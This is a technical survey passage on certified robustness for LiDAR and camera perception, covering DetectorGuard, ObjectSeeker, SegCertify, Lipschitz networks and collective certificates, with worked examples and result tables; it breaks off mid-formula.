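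Processing twenty groups would take about a third of a second at the speed of PointPillars, compared with 32 seconds for median smoothing with 2,000 runs, but nobody seems to have published a voting certificate for detection in LiDAR scenes. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari list countermeasures for full scans, including CARLO, which uses the physics of occlusion to identify false points but does not certify robustness.

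### Certified detection against image patches

Certificates for camera images already provide this weaker kind of guarantee. They cover hiding attacks, in which an attacker places a printed patch in the scene to make a detector miss an object. The attacker can choose any pattern for the patch but cannot change the rest of the image.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs a second network alongside an ordinary detector. The second network estimates where objects of any kind are, and each of its features depends on only a 33×33-pixel square. In a 416×416-pixel image, a 32×32-pixel patch can therefore affect at most 64 of the 2,304 feature positions. The network also replaces negative evidence with zero, so the patch can remove evidence for an object but cannot add evidence against it. The system raises an alert if the network finds a cluster of evidence that no box from the detector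 covers.

To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal go through every possible patch position, set all the evidence the patch could affect to zero, and check that a large enough cluster remains inside the object's box. If one remains for every position, the system will either detect part of the object or raise an alert. They argue that this guarantee is enough for many driving decisions, because a car that mistakes another vehicle for a pedestrian can still stop.

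The guarantee has a gap in crowded scenes because any box that covers the evidence prevents an alert, even if the box belongs to another object. If a pedestrian stands in front of a bus, the box for the bus can cover the pedestrian's evidence, and the pedestrian can disappear from the output without an alert.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) uses masks instead of alerts. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and hides each side of every line in turn, which gives 120 masked images. Some of the masks hide the whole patch, and an ordinary detector can then find objects in the visible part. The system combines the resulting boxes with those from the full image.

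The combination step deletes a box from a masked image if a box of the same class from the full image covers more than 60% of it. An attacker can exploit this by creating a box that covers only slightly more than 60%, and the certificate accounts for that. For example, if the masked image gives a box that covers exactly half of the object and nothing else, the final output must contain a box that covers at least 30% of the object. The main experiments require only that the final box covers some part of the object and has the right class.

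The table gives certified recall, the share of labelled objects with a certificate, for three sets of patch positions. The patch covers 1% of the image, except in KITTI, where it covers about 0.6%. Without an attack, the detectors found 80% of the objects in both KITTI and VOC (a collection of everyday photographs) and 60% of those in COCO.

| Method and detector | Images | Patch far away | Patch close by | Patch on the object |
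|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, YOLOv4 | KITTI | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| DetectorGuard, YOLOR | VOC | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, YOLOR | VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| DetectorGuard, YOLOR | COCO | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, YOLOR | COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

Both methods work best when the patch is far from the object. On the KITTI road images, only one object in 48 kept a certificate when the patch was on the object, partly because a patch of fixed size can hide much of a small object, such as a distant car. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues exclude patches that cover an entire object, because not even a person could detect it. Covering an entire object in a camera image is equivalent to deleting all of its LiDAR returns.

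Neither method reduced average precision on unaltered images by more than about 1.4 percentage points, but DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 raised a false alert on 1.7% of KITTI images. For a camera recording 10 images a second, that would be an average of one false alert about every six seconds. ObjectSeeker raises no alerts but has to process all 120 masked images. Neither certificate rules out false boxes.

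Masking could suit LiDAR better than hashing when the changed points are close together. A system could delete all the points on one side of a line through the scan and run the detector on the rest. A distant car would keep all 60 of its returns if the line separated it from the false points, whereas hashing would divide those returns among the groups. But if an attacker can scatter changes on both sides of every line, no mask removes them all.

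### Adding a camera

A car with no LiDAR returns may still be visible to a camera, so adding a camera offers a way around the limit on deleted points. *MMCert* tests its certificate for multi-modal models on road segmentation, which labels each pixel of a KITTI camera image as free road or not. The network takes the camera image and a depth image as input, both 375 by 1,242 pixels.

The method takes 100 random samples, each with 9,000 camera pixels and 1,000 depth pixels, and combines the predicted labels by majority vote. A given depth pixel appears in only 0.2% of samples, compared with 1.9% for a given camera pixel, so changing a depth pixel affects fewer votes. This split makes sense if the attacker can change more depth pixels than camera pixels. In the road tests, it did better than drawing 10,000 pixels from both images together, for every combination of attack budgets tested.

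The method uses only 100 samples, which limits what it can certify. It divides an error allowance of 0.1% among 465,750 pixels, so each label needs very strong evidence. By the paper's theorem, even a unanimous vote can certify a label against at most 17 modified pixels in each image, or about 170 if only the depth image changes. These figures are calculated with the standard upper confidence limit, because the formula printed in *MMCert* gives a limit of zero for any label with no votes, which is too low after so few samples.

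A limit on changed depth pixels is also not the same as a limit on changed LiDAR points. The depth image has almost four times as many pixels as an average KITTI scan has points, so if it has no gaps, many of its values must be interpolated. One false LiDAR point could then change several depth pixels.

MMCert still covers only a limited number of deleted points, because its certificate no longer applies once the attacker changes too many depth pixels, even if the camera image is intact. A simpler combination would report an object whenever either a camera detector or a LiDAR vote finds it. Its presence guarantee would hold as long as either sensor's guarantee held, so an attacker would have to defeat both sensors to hide a car, but only one to create a false car.

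## Certifying the label of each point

A segmenter gives every point one label from a fixed list, so a certificate for one label has the same form as in classification. Segmentation avoids the problems of finding and matching boxes because each label already belongs to a known point and no later step deletes overlapping candidates.

The main difficulty is the number of labels. A KITTI scan with 120,000 points and 19 classes requires about 2.2 million score comparisons. Some points always lie close to a decision boundary, for example where a tyre meets the road, so a certificate that requires every label to stay the same will fail for almost any scan. Sampling-based methods also have a small chance of error for each label, and these chances add up.

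Comparing each point's label before and after a perturbation works only if both scans contain the same points. A deleted point has no new label, and an added point has no original label to compare with. The methods below therefore cover points that move, but not points that appear or disappear.

### Deterministic bounds for object parts

Lorenz and colleagues applied 3DCertify to a PointNet that labels the parts of ShapeNet objects, which are computer models of things like chairs and aeroplanes. Each object had 64 points and rotated about its vertical axis. They divided the range of angles into 5° slices and bounded every point's scores within each slice. The table shows the share of correctly labelled points whose label they certified, for four ways of bounding the positions of the rotated points.

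| Bounds on the rotated points | Turns of up to 5° | Turns of up to 10° |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 44.1% | 32.2% |
| Intervals refined by further splitting | 50.5% | 46.5% |
| 3DCertify, linear bounds from optimization | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| 3DCertify, linear bounds from a Taylor expansion | 96.5% | 95.6% |

Plain intervals do much worse because they do not link the positions of the points to the single angle.

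For rotations of up to 5°, the certified share was still 95.5% with 1,024 points, whereas for classification it fell steeply over the same range of sizes. The two tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that a point's own position is strong evidence of which part it belongs to, so its label depends less on the features pooled from all the points, where the bounds are loosest.

These certificates need no statistical correction because each one is a proof for every angle in the range, so all the certified labels hold together. On average, about 61 of 64 correctly labelled points are certified to keep their labels at any angle up to 10°. Certifying a whole object is much harder. If each point independently had a 95.6% chance of certification, only 6% of objects would have all 64 labels certified.

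Lorenz and colleagues report no segmentation results for points that shift independently. In 3DCertify, classifiers were far harder to certify against such shifts than against rotations. Unlike most LiDAR segmenters, PointNet also has no voxel boundaries for points to cross.

### How one unstable point defeats a vote

Randomized smoothing can handle independent shifts and larger networks. Fischer and colleagues describe two direct ways to apply it to segmentation, and neither works well.

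One way to certify every point's label is to treat the complete list of labels as a single class and take a vote among the lists from many noisy runs. Suppose each of 2,048 points keeps its usual label in 99.9% of runs, independently of the others. All the points then keep their usual labels in only 13% of runs, so no list gets a majority. With 120,000 points, the chance that a run produces the usual list is about 10⁻⁵².

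The other way is to certify every point separately and use the smallest radius for the whole cloud. If the vote on even one point is evenly split, the method must abstain on the whole cloud. The expected number of false certificates also grows with the number of points. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false, an object with 2,048 points could have two false certificates on average, and a KITTI scan with about 120,000 points could have 120.

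### The SegCertify algorithm

Fischer and colleagues' solution, SegCertify, abstains on unstable points and certifies the rest. The user chooses a threshold τ between 0.5 and 1, a noise level σ and an error allowance α for the whole cloud. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the segmenter on a small batch of noisy copies, and take each point's most common label as its candidate.
2. Run the segmenter on a larger batch of new copies, and count how often each point receives its candidate label. Each run labels every point, so all the points share the same copies.
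3. Calculate a p-value for each point with a binomial test. This is the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one if the candidate's true probability were only τ.
4. Use a multiple-testing correction to decide which p-values are small enough. The correction limits the chance of even one false certificate in the cloud to α.
5. Return the candidate label for each point that passes, and abstain on the others.

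Every label that SegCertify returns has the same certified radius,

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ).

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, accepts a p-value only if it is at most α/N, where N is the number of points. With 2,048 points, 100 copies, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001, at least 95 of the 100 copies must agree on a point's label.

The Holm correction is less strict than Bonferroni but gives the same guarantee. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with α/N, α/(N − 1) and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Suppose four points have p-values of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0004 and 0.2, and α is 0.001. Bonferroni's limit is 0.00025, so only the first point passes. Holm's limits are 0.00025, 0.00033, 0.0005 and 0.001, so the first three pass. On ShapeNet, though, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point when Fischer and colleagues replaced Holm with Bonferroni.

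Fischer and colleagues also compared the methods on synthetic data with 100 components, one of them five times as error-prone as the rest. SegCertify kept working after the two direct methods had failed, but with 100 copies it certified fewer components as the ordinary error rate rose towards 10%. The researchers mainly blame wrong candidate labels, but at a 10% error rate a wrong majority among 100 copies is practically impossible. The test is a more likely cause, because it requires about 93 of 100 copies to agree and on average only 90 do for these components. With 1,000 copies, SegCertify certified nearly all the components.

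### A certified label can become an abstention

The theorem behind SegCertify is slightly stronger than its proof supports. It states that the thresholded model returns the same label for every perturbation within the radius, but the proof shows only that the label keeps a majority.

For example, suppose a point receives the label "car" in 80% of noisy runs, and τ is 0.75. A perturbation of the full certified length can reduce this share to 57%. "Car" is still the most common label, but the model abstains because the share is below 0.75. To guarantee that the point still passes the threshold, "car" would need a share of at least 91% before the perturbation.

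An attacker therefore can't change a certified label into a different one, but might be able to remove it. A motion planner that ignored points without a label would not be safe under this guarantee. It would have to treat them as possible obstacles or use the majority label without the threshold.

### Results on ShapeNet

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 ShapeNet objects with 2,048 points each, using PointNet++ trained on noisy data. One version of the network received only each point's coordinates, while the other also received the surface normal, the direction the surface faces at that point. The table gives the results for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, with lengths in rescaled coordinates. An abstention counts as an incorrect label.

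| τ | Copies | Radius | Correct, coordinates only | Abstained | Correct, with normals | Abstained | Time per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 62% | 32% | 78% | 16% | 54 s |
| 0.85 | 1,000 | 0.26 | 52% | 44% | 71% | 25% | 54 s |
| 0.95 | 10,000 | 0.41 | 41% | 56% | 62% | 35% | 497 s |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.58 | 20% | 78% | 39% | 60% | 497 s |

Without smoothing, the same networks labelled 81% of points correctly from coordinates alone and 86% with normals. Networks trained without noise reached 90% and 91%.

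The results with normals are too optimistic for LiDAR, because the researchers added noise only to the coordinates and left the normals exact. Software has to estimate normals from neighbouring points because a LiDAR sensor does not measure them, so moving the points would also change the normals.

At τ = 0.75 and with coordinates only, correct labels and abstentions account for 94% of points. The other 6% received a wrong label with a certificate. Abstention does not remove these errors because they are stable.

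Raising the threshold is also a slow way to increase the radius. With σ = 0.5 for both training and smoothing, and τ = 0.85, Fischer and colleagues again labelled 41% of points correctly, but at a radius of 0.52 instead of 0.41. This took 54 seconds instead of 497, because the lower threshold needed a tenth of the copies.

SegCertify lost much less accuracy on Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs. At full resolution, it labelled 88% of pixels correctly, compared with 91% for the same network without smoothing. Fischer and colleagues explain that noise changes a pixel's colour but not its place in the image, whereas it can move a 3D point to a different part of the object. On a car, noise of 0.25 would correspond to 63 cm, enough to move a point from the door to the roof.

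The radius of 0.17 would be a total displacement of 43 cm on the same car, or just under 1 cm per point if spread equally over 2,048 points. Covering the 2 cm sensor error stated for nuScenes would require a radius of about 0.36, at which the coordinates-only network would correctly label fewer than half of the points.

### From 2,048 points to a full scan

The number of tests turns out to be a minor problem. If all n noisy copies agree on a point's label, its p-value is τⁿ. Under the Bonferroni correction, the point therefore passes if

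n ≥ ln(N/α) / ln(1/τ).

With α = 0.001 and τ = 0.75, this takes 51 copies for 2,048 points and 65 for a scan of 120,000. The number of copies grows with the logarithm of N, so 59 times as many points require only 27% more copies.

Below this minimum, SegCertify certifies nothing. Holm's correction doesn't help, because its first step uses the same limit as Bonferroni's. The formula fits an experiment in which Fischer and colleagues used 300 copies of each Cityscapes image, which has 2.1 million pixels. Under the formula, no pixel can pass once τ exceeds about 0.93. In the experiment, accuracy declined gradually up to 0.92 and then dropped suddenly.

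Unstable labels increase the number of copies needed much more. The table shows how many copies a point needs to have a roughly even chance of passing, with the same α and τ. These are calculations from the binomial test, not published measurements.

| Share of noisy runs that give the same label | 2,048 points | 120,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 65 |
| 90% | 175 | 230 |
| 80% | 1,700 | 2,300 |
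| 75% or less | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A developer could relax the correction by allowing a few false certificates per scan. Fischer and colleagues found that allowing even one made a large difference in a synthetic test with a million components. For a KITTI scan, allowing up to 12 would reduce the minimum number of copies from 65 to 56. But a pedestrian at 70 m returns about 12 points, and the allowance doesn't limit where the false certificates occur, so they could all fall on one pedestrian.

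Run time is a larger obstacle. Computing the p-values alone took Fischer and colleagues about 30 seconds per Cityscapes image with 100 noisy copies. The same code would take almost two seconds for 120,000 points. If a segmenter took a tenth of a second per scan, running it on 110 noisy copies would add 11 seconds.

All 120,000 points also have to share the radius, which leaves half a millimetre each with noise of 25 cm and τ = 0.75.

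### Certificates without sampling

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid sampling by building a network that cannot react strongly to small changes. A network has Lipschitz constant L if a change of length e in the input changes its output scores by a length of at most L × e. If a pixel's top score leads the second by M, no perturbation shorter than

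M / (√2 L)

can change its label. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, for example, the radius is 0.35. This certificate is deterministic and requires only one run of the network.

The table compares the method with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Lipschitz network's accuracy is a worst case for the whole image, based on how many pixels one shared perturbation could change.

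| Perturbation length | Method | Copies | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 60 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63 s |

SegCertify probably did poorly with 60 copies because 60 is close to the minimum. At the noise level that worked best with 80 copies, an image of this size needs at least 57 copies that all agree, so 60 leave almost no room for disagreement. The Lipschitz network was about 600 times as fast at similar accuracy, but SegCertify did better with more copies, especially at the larger perturbation length.

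Massena and colleagues did not test point clouds, and their method would not transfer directly to most LiDAR segmenters. A voxel-based network has no finite Lipschitz constant if a tiny shift of a point across a voxel wall can change the network's features by a fixed amount. The method would suit networks that use no grid, or whose grid shares each point smoothly between neighbouring cells. Massena and colleagues also excluded attention-based networks, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

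A weaker alternative is to bound the network's scores for most perturbations instead of all. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) does this for images by running the network on 8,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image. With 99.7% confidence, the resulting bounds hold for at least 99.9% of perturbations drawn from the same distribution. This may be enough for random sensor noise if the distribution is realistic. It does not protect against an attacker, who can search for one of the remaining perturbations.

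### Coarser labels instead of abstention

An unstable point often switches between related classes. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) uses this to certify a broader class where SegCertify would abstain. Its method, AdaptiveCertify, arranges the classes in a tree. In the Cityscapes tree, "bus" belongs to "vehicle", which belongs to "dynamic obstacle".

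AdaptiveCertify uses the first batch of noisy copies to choose a level of the tree for each pixel. It averages the network's class probabilities over the batch and chooses a level with broader classes when the gap between the two most likely classes is smaller. It then converts the labels from the second batch to the chosen level and applies the same test and correction as SegCertify. The guarantee stays valid because the copies used to choose the level are separate from those used in the test.

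Suppose a LiDAR point receives the label "car" in 48% of noisy runs, "truck" in 45% and "vegetation" in 7%. SegCertify abstains because no label reaches the threshold of 0.75. At the next level of the label hierarchy, "vehicle" combines the car and truck votes, so it has 93% and can pass.

Broader labels carry less information, so Anani and colleagues measure certified information gain instead of certified accuracy. A correct label that covers G of the K original classes scores

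1 − ln G / ln K.

With 19 classes, an exact label scores 1, a label covering two classes scores 0.76, and a label covering six classes scores 0.39. Wrong labels and abstentions score 0. The table gives results for 100 images from each of four datasets. ACDC contains driving scenes in bad weather and at night, and the last two datasets contain everyday photographs.

| Dataset | Abstained, SegCertify | Abstained, AdaptiveCertify | Information gain, SegCertify | Information gain, AdaptiveCertify |
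|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.3% | 5.2% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ACDC | 21.8% | 16.4% | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| PASCAL-Context | 20.6% | 16.1% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 21.7% | 14.2% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

AdaptiveCertify reduced abstentions by a fifth to a third but raised information gain by only 0.01 to 0.02. The researchers chose the gap thresholds separately for each dataset to maximize information gain, so the improvement might be smaller on new kinds of scenes.

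Information gain is also a poor measure of how useful a label is for driving. It depends only on how many classes a label covers, so it scores "vehicle" lower than "car" even when either would require braking. Anani and colleagues point out that knowing whether an area is drivable is more useful than an abstention. A tree designed for driving could separate drivable from non-drivable areas near the top and group classes that require the same response.

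No label hierarchy helps when a point's predicted label switches between "pedestrian" and "road", because any label that covers both is useless to a planner. This confusion is likely near the ground, where 25 cm of noise can move a point on the road to the height of a pedestrian's shin.

### What an average over points hides

Most certified segmentation results weight every point or pixel equally, which favours large surfaces such as roads and buildings. A pedestrian 24 m away accounts for about 100 of the 120,000 points in a KITTI scan, or 0.08%, so a method that abstained on every pedestrian point could still certify over 99% of a scan.

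Results on photographs suggest that small classes suffer more. In one SegCertify test on PASCAL-Context, Fischer and colleagues labelled 29% of pixels correctly, but the mean IoU was only 0.01. IoU measures the overlap between the pixels that receive a class label and those that should have it, and the mean weights every class equally. The certified labels therefore came almost entirely from a few common classes.

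Abstentions also concentrate at the edges of objects. On Cityscapes, SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of pixels at class boundaries and 5.1% elsewhere. AdaptiveCertify reduced these to 13.7% and 3.7%. Distant objects consist mostly of edges. A pedestrian, for example, may be only one or two LiDAR columns wide at a distance.

Nobody seems to have published certified segmentation results for full LiDAR datasets such as SemanticKITTI and nuScenes, or for indoor scans such as S3DIS and ScanNet. *TPC* (2022), in its review of smoothing for point cloud segmentation, mentions only Fischer and colleagues' work, which covers single ShapeNet objects. A first test on SemanticKITTI could use SegCertify without a new theorem, because SegCertify works with any segmenter and the number of points adds little to the sampling. The test would need a segmenter trained on noisy scans, and separate results for each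 class and distance.

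## Certifying many points under one shared perturbation

SegCertify tests each point's label separately and then counts the labels that pass. This count lets an attacker choose a different worst-case scan for every point. A real attacker can produce only one altered scan at a time, and a change that makes one label wrong may not affect a label across the road. A collective certificate is a lower bound on the number of labels that stay correct under one shared perturbation.

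Let cₙ(P′) be 1 if point n has its correct label in the altered scan P′, and 0 if it does not. Separate certificates bound

Σₙ min cₙ(P′),

where each point has its own minimum over P′. A collective certificate bounds

min Σₙ cₙ(P′),

where one minimum applies to all the points together. The collective value is never smaller, because no single scan can do more damage than the worst scan for each point.

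### Three clusters of points

Suppose a scan contains three clusters of 100 points each. The labels in a cluster depend only on that cluster's own points, and they all stay correct unless an attacker moves at least two of those points. Moving two can change all 100 labels. The attacker may move any three points in the scan.

The attacker has three moves. Two are enough to defeat any one cluster, so separate certificates guarantee none of the 300 labels. Defeating two clusters takes four moves, so the attacker can defeat only one, and a collective certificate guarantees 200 labels.

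| Points the attacker may move | Labels guaranteed, separate | Labels guaranteed, collective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 200 |
| 4 or 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 |

The collective certificate does not identify which 200 labels will survive, since the attacker can choose any of the three clusters.

### Receptive fields in an integer program

The example depends on locality, meaning that each label has a limited receptive field. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2021) uses locality to combine separate certificates into a collective one.

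They start with an ordinary certificate for each output n, which gives pₙ, the smallest number of changes that the certificate cannot rule out as harmful. They also record ψₙₘ, which is 1 if input m is in the receptive field of output n, and 0 otherwise. An integer program, an optimization problem with whole-number variables, then finds the most damaging way to spend a budget of r changes:

maximize Σₙ tₙ

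subject to Σₘ ψₙₘ bₘ ≥ pₙ tₙ for every n, and Σₘ bₘ ≤ r.

Here bₘ is the number of changes at input m, and tₙ is 1 if output n may fail and 0 if it cannot. The first constraint allows tₙ to be 1 only if at least pₙ changes fall inside that output's receptive field. The collective certificate is the number of outputs minus the maximum. In the example, pₙ is 2 for every label and r is 3, so the maximum is 100 and the certificate is 200.

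Integer programs can take a very long time to solve, so Schuchardt and colleagues usually let the variables take fractional values. This linear relaxation is much faster to solve and still sound, because it only gives the attacker more options. In the example, the attacker can now use 1.5 moves on one cluster and 1.5 on another, and the relaxed program counts each label in both clusters as three-quarters lost. This adds up to 150 lost labels, so the program guarantees only 150 labels instead of 200.

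The experiments used graph neural networks, which label each node of a graph from its own features and those of nearby nodes. The attacker could delete binary features anywhere in the graph. The table gives the average number of deletions certified. Citeseer is a citation network, and the other two graphs come from collections of text.

| Dataset | Nodes | Separate | Collective | Time per certificate |
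|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 7.18 | 351.73 | 0.29 s |
| Reuters | 862 | 6.54 | 265.62 | 0.11 s |
| WebKB | 877 | 8.08 | 309.32 | 0.12 s |

These averages exaggerate the practical gain. They weight each budget by the share of nodes certified at it, so a small share at very large budgets can raise the average considerably. The gain was more modest on Cora-ML, another citation network, where the largest number of feature deletions with at least half of the nodes certified rose from 6 to 39.

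The relaxation lost little accuracy in these tests. Schuchardt and colleagues found a gap of at most 4.3% between the relaxed and integer programs on budgets small enough for them to solve both. The integer program took up to 94 hours. The relaxed program took about five and a half minutes for the largest graph, which has 19,717 nodes, about a sixth of the number of points in a KITTI scan.

### Localized smoothing

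Changes beyond an output's receptive field can be masked out only if they have no effect on that output. Many models are only softly local, meaning each output depends mostly on nearby inputs but can be affected by any input. Ordinary smoothing cannot use soft locality. SegCertify gives every certified label the same radius, so a perturbation larger than that radius exceeds the limit for all of them, wherever it occurs. Accounting for the fact that the labels share one perturbation therefore does not change the number certified.

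*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) divides an image into a grid and smooths each cell's labels separately. To label a cell, the method adds little noise to that cell and more to distant ones. This preserves detail near the cell and makes its labels less sensitive to changes far away.

If δ_d is the change to input value d, σ_d is the noise added there, and p is the share of noisy runs that give the winning label, that label is safe as long as

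Σ_d δ_d²/σ_d² < (Φ⁻¹(p))².

A change of a given size therefore counts less where there is more noise. Each label has its own weights 1/σ_d², which replace the receptive-field mask ψ. The budget is now the sum of squared changes instead of the number of changed inputs.

For example, suppose a LiDAR scan has two regions. The noise is 5 cm in the region being labelled and 50 cm in the other, and every label wins 90% of its noisy runs. A displacement of 6.4 cm within one region is enough to break that region's certificates. Breaking both regions' certificates takes a total displacement of 9.0 cm. If an attacker can make a total displacement of 8 cm, separate certificates guarantee no labels, while the collective certificate guarantees all the labels in one region. With 100 such regions, breaking every certificate would take 45 cm.

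Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method with a U-Net, a common encoder-decoder network, on 100 Pascal-VOC photographs reduced to half size, using a 3 × 5 grid. With one choice of noise levels, the linear program gave guarantees up to a perturbation length of 1.15, compared with 0.45 for naively counting the localized certificates. Compared with one SegCertify setting, localized smoothing raised mean IoU from 46.3% to 52.4% and the average certified radius from 0.24 to 0.25.

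Both methods used 10,240 noisy copies per label in this comparison, but localized smoothing needs separate copies for each of the 15 cells, or 153,600 in total. When the researchers also gave SegCertify 153,600 copies, it did better than localized smoothing over most of the range, although localized smoothing was still better for some of the more accurate models.

The results on Cityscapes street scenes were worse. Schuchardt and colleagues used DeepLabV3, a segmenter with a wider receptive field, and a grid of 24 cells. Even with 24 times as many copies in total, localized smoothing beat SegCertify only for models with a mean IoU of 0.21 or less, which are too inaccurate to be useful. They suggest that DeepLabV3 may be less local than U-Net, that distance on the grid may be a poor guide to what the network uses, or that training without localized noise may have hurt the results. They did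 not determine which of these explanations was right.

Solving the linear program took Schuchardt and colleagues about 3 seconds per Cityscapes image, compared with 20 minutes for 153,600 noisy runs. They grouped labels by grid cell and rounded their limits down to 2,048 values, which kept the program small however many pixels the image had. The same grouping would work for 120,000 LiDAR points.

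### A shared limit on all the scores

Lipschitz networks allow a collective certificate that does not need locality. The Lipschitz constant limits the combined change in all the output scores, so changing one label leaves less change available for the others. Massena and colleagues count the labels an attacker can change by solving a knapsack problem. They sort the correct labels by certified radius and add up the squared radii, smallest first, until the next one would push the sum above the squared length of the perturbation. The number of radii in the sum is the maximum number of correct labels that can change.

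Suppose each of 120,000 correctly labelled points has a certified radius of 2 cm, and an attacker is limited to a total displacement of 10 cm. Separate certificates guarantee nothing, but the knapsack bound guarantees that at most 25 labels can change, because 25 × 2² = 10². The bound may still be pessimistic because it allows every change in the scores within the limit, including changes no real input could cause.

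This bound could also cover measurement error, which affects every point. If all 120,000 points move by 2 cm, the squared length of the perturbation is 120,000 × 2² cm². If every label has a radius of 4 cm, changing one uses at least 4² cm² of that total, so at most a quarter of the labels can change. If the radii were 2 cm, the bound would not guarantee any of the labels.

Locality helps less against this kind of error. It still reduces the perturbation each label must withstand, because only errors inside the label's receptive field count. If each point moves by 2 cm, the combined perturbation has a Euclidean length of 63 cm for a receptive field of 1,000 points, compared with almost 7 m for the full scan. But if every point can move by 2 cm regardless of the others, the attacker doesn't have to divide a shared budget between regions, and the worst errors for two separate regions can occur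 together. A collective certificate therefore guarantees no more labels than separate certificates with the same receptive fields.

### Which LiDAR segmenters are local

A few sparse convolutions with 3 × 3 × 3 weights keep the receptive field small, but encoder-decoder networks widen it quickly by reducing the resolution. For example, suppose a network halves its resolution four times, with two such convolutions at each of five resolutions in the encoder and each of four in the decoder. Without counting the layers that change the resolution, a label can depend on voxels up to 92 steps away, or 4.6 m with 5 cm voxels. A fifth halving increases this to 188 steps, or 9.4 m.

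Two pedestrians 15 m apart would then share no inputs in the smaller network but some in the larger one. All the labels within a single pedestrian depend on nearly the same inputs in either network. The integer program could therefore treat distant objects separately, but not the parts of one object.

Global pooling removes strict locality. The PointNet that Lorenz and colleagues certified gives every point a feature pooled from the whole object, so moving any point might affect any label. Attention across the whole scan has the same effect, but attention within fixed windows does not. Fischer and colleagues objected to the integer program on similar grounds, noting that modern segmenters commonly rely on global information. The title of *Efficiently Expanding Receptive Fields* (2024) suggests that point cloud research is also moving away from small receptive fields.

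Steps outside the network can break locality too. PointNet++ usually selects its subset by repeatedly taking the point farthest from those already chosen, so moving one point can change later choices anywhere in the scan. The limits described earlier on the total number of voxels have a similar effect.

Localized smoothing could still help if these distant effects are weak. But the noise levels must not depend on the perturbed coordinates, because the proof assumes the same noise for the original and altered scans. If the noise levels depended on each point's location, an attacker could change a point's noise by moving it into another region. Dividing the scan by beam direction would avoid this if the attacker can change only the measured range.

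### When a moved point gains new neighbours

The three-cluster example counts a moved point only in the cluster it leaves. In a real scan, the point may also arrive in another cluster and affect the labels there. Suppose a cluster can fail after any two changes, where a change is a point leaving or arriving. The attacker can move one point from the first cluster to the second, one from the second to the third, and one from the third to the first. Each cluster has then lost one point and gained one, so all three can fail, and the collective guarantee falls from 200 labels to none.

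A point shifted by a centimetre can only reach voxels next to its original position, so enlarging each receptive field by that distance covers every case. But if an attacker can change a beam's range by several metres, the program has to count each move at both the old and new positions. Schuchardt and colleagues already handle several kinds of change at once by replacing pₙ with a list of the smallest harmful combinations, such as two departures or one departure and one arrival.

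Networks that use each point's k nearest neighbours are harder to certify this way. If an attacker removes nearby points, the search extends to points farther away, and an added point can displace an existing neighbour. Schuchardt and colleagues faced the same problem with attackers who add links to a graph. A receptive field must include every input that could influence the label under some allowed perturbation, so if the attacker can add any link, it must include the whole graph. Searching within a fixed distance avoids this, provided that any limit on the number of neighbours does not introduce new dependencies.

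False echoes resemble the injected nodes in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024). That method also relaxes its optimization problem to a linear program. When the attack budget is small, the relaxation may do no better than separate certificates, according to the paper. Collective and separate certificates are easy to combine because they use the same noisy runs.

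*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) argues that robustness definitions should account for symmetries in both the input and the output, such as the arbitrary order of the points in a cloud. For segmentation, reordering the points should not count toward the attacker's perturbation budget, and a fair comparison must reorder the labels in the same way.

### Shared votes

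The voting scheme for ground cells described earlier could use a collective certificate even if the detector has no locality. Suppose three distant cars each have votes from six of the 20 groups, the system needs five votes to mark a car, and no group votes for more than one of the cars. Two added or deleted points could change two groups and hide any one car, so separate certificates guarantee none of the three. But hiding two cars would take changes to four groups, so a collective certificate guarantees that at least two cars stay marked.

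*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses this kind of calculation for attacks on training data. Its method divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and finds the smallest share of test cases that can stay correct under one shared attack budget. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses an integer program to certify models against attackers who change training labels.

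Nobody seems to have published a collective certificate for LiDAR segmentation or any other point cloud task.

### Protecting whole objects

A certificate that counts points gives 50 wrong labels the same weight wherever they occur. Scattered across a road, they may have no effect on driving, because the correct labels around them still show where the road is. But a pedestrian 34 m away returns only about 50 points, so 50 errors could mislabel every point on that person.

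A developer can add objects to the integer program with one new variable for each. Let yₒ be 1 if object o may be lost, and let mₒ be the number of wrong labels that would make the vehicle miss it. The constraint

Σ tₙ ≥ mₒ yₒ,

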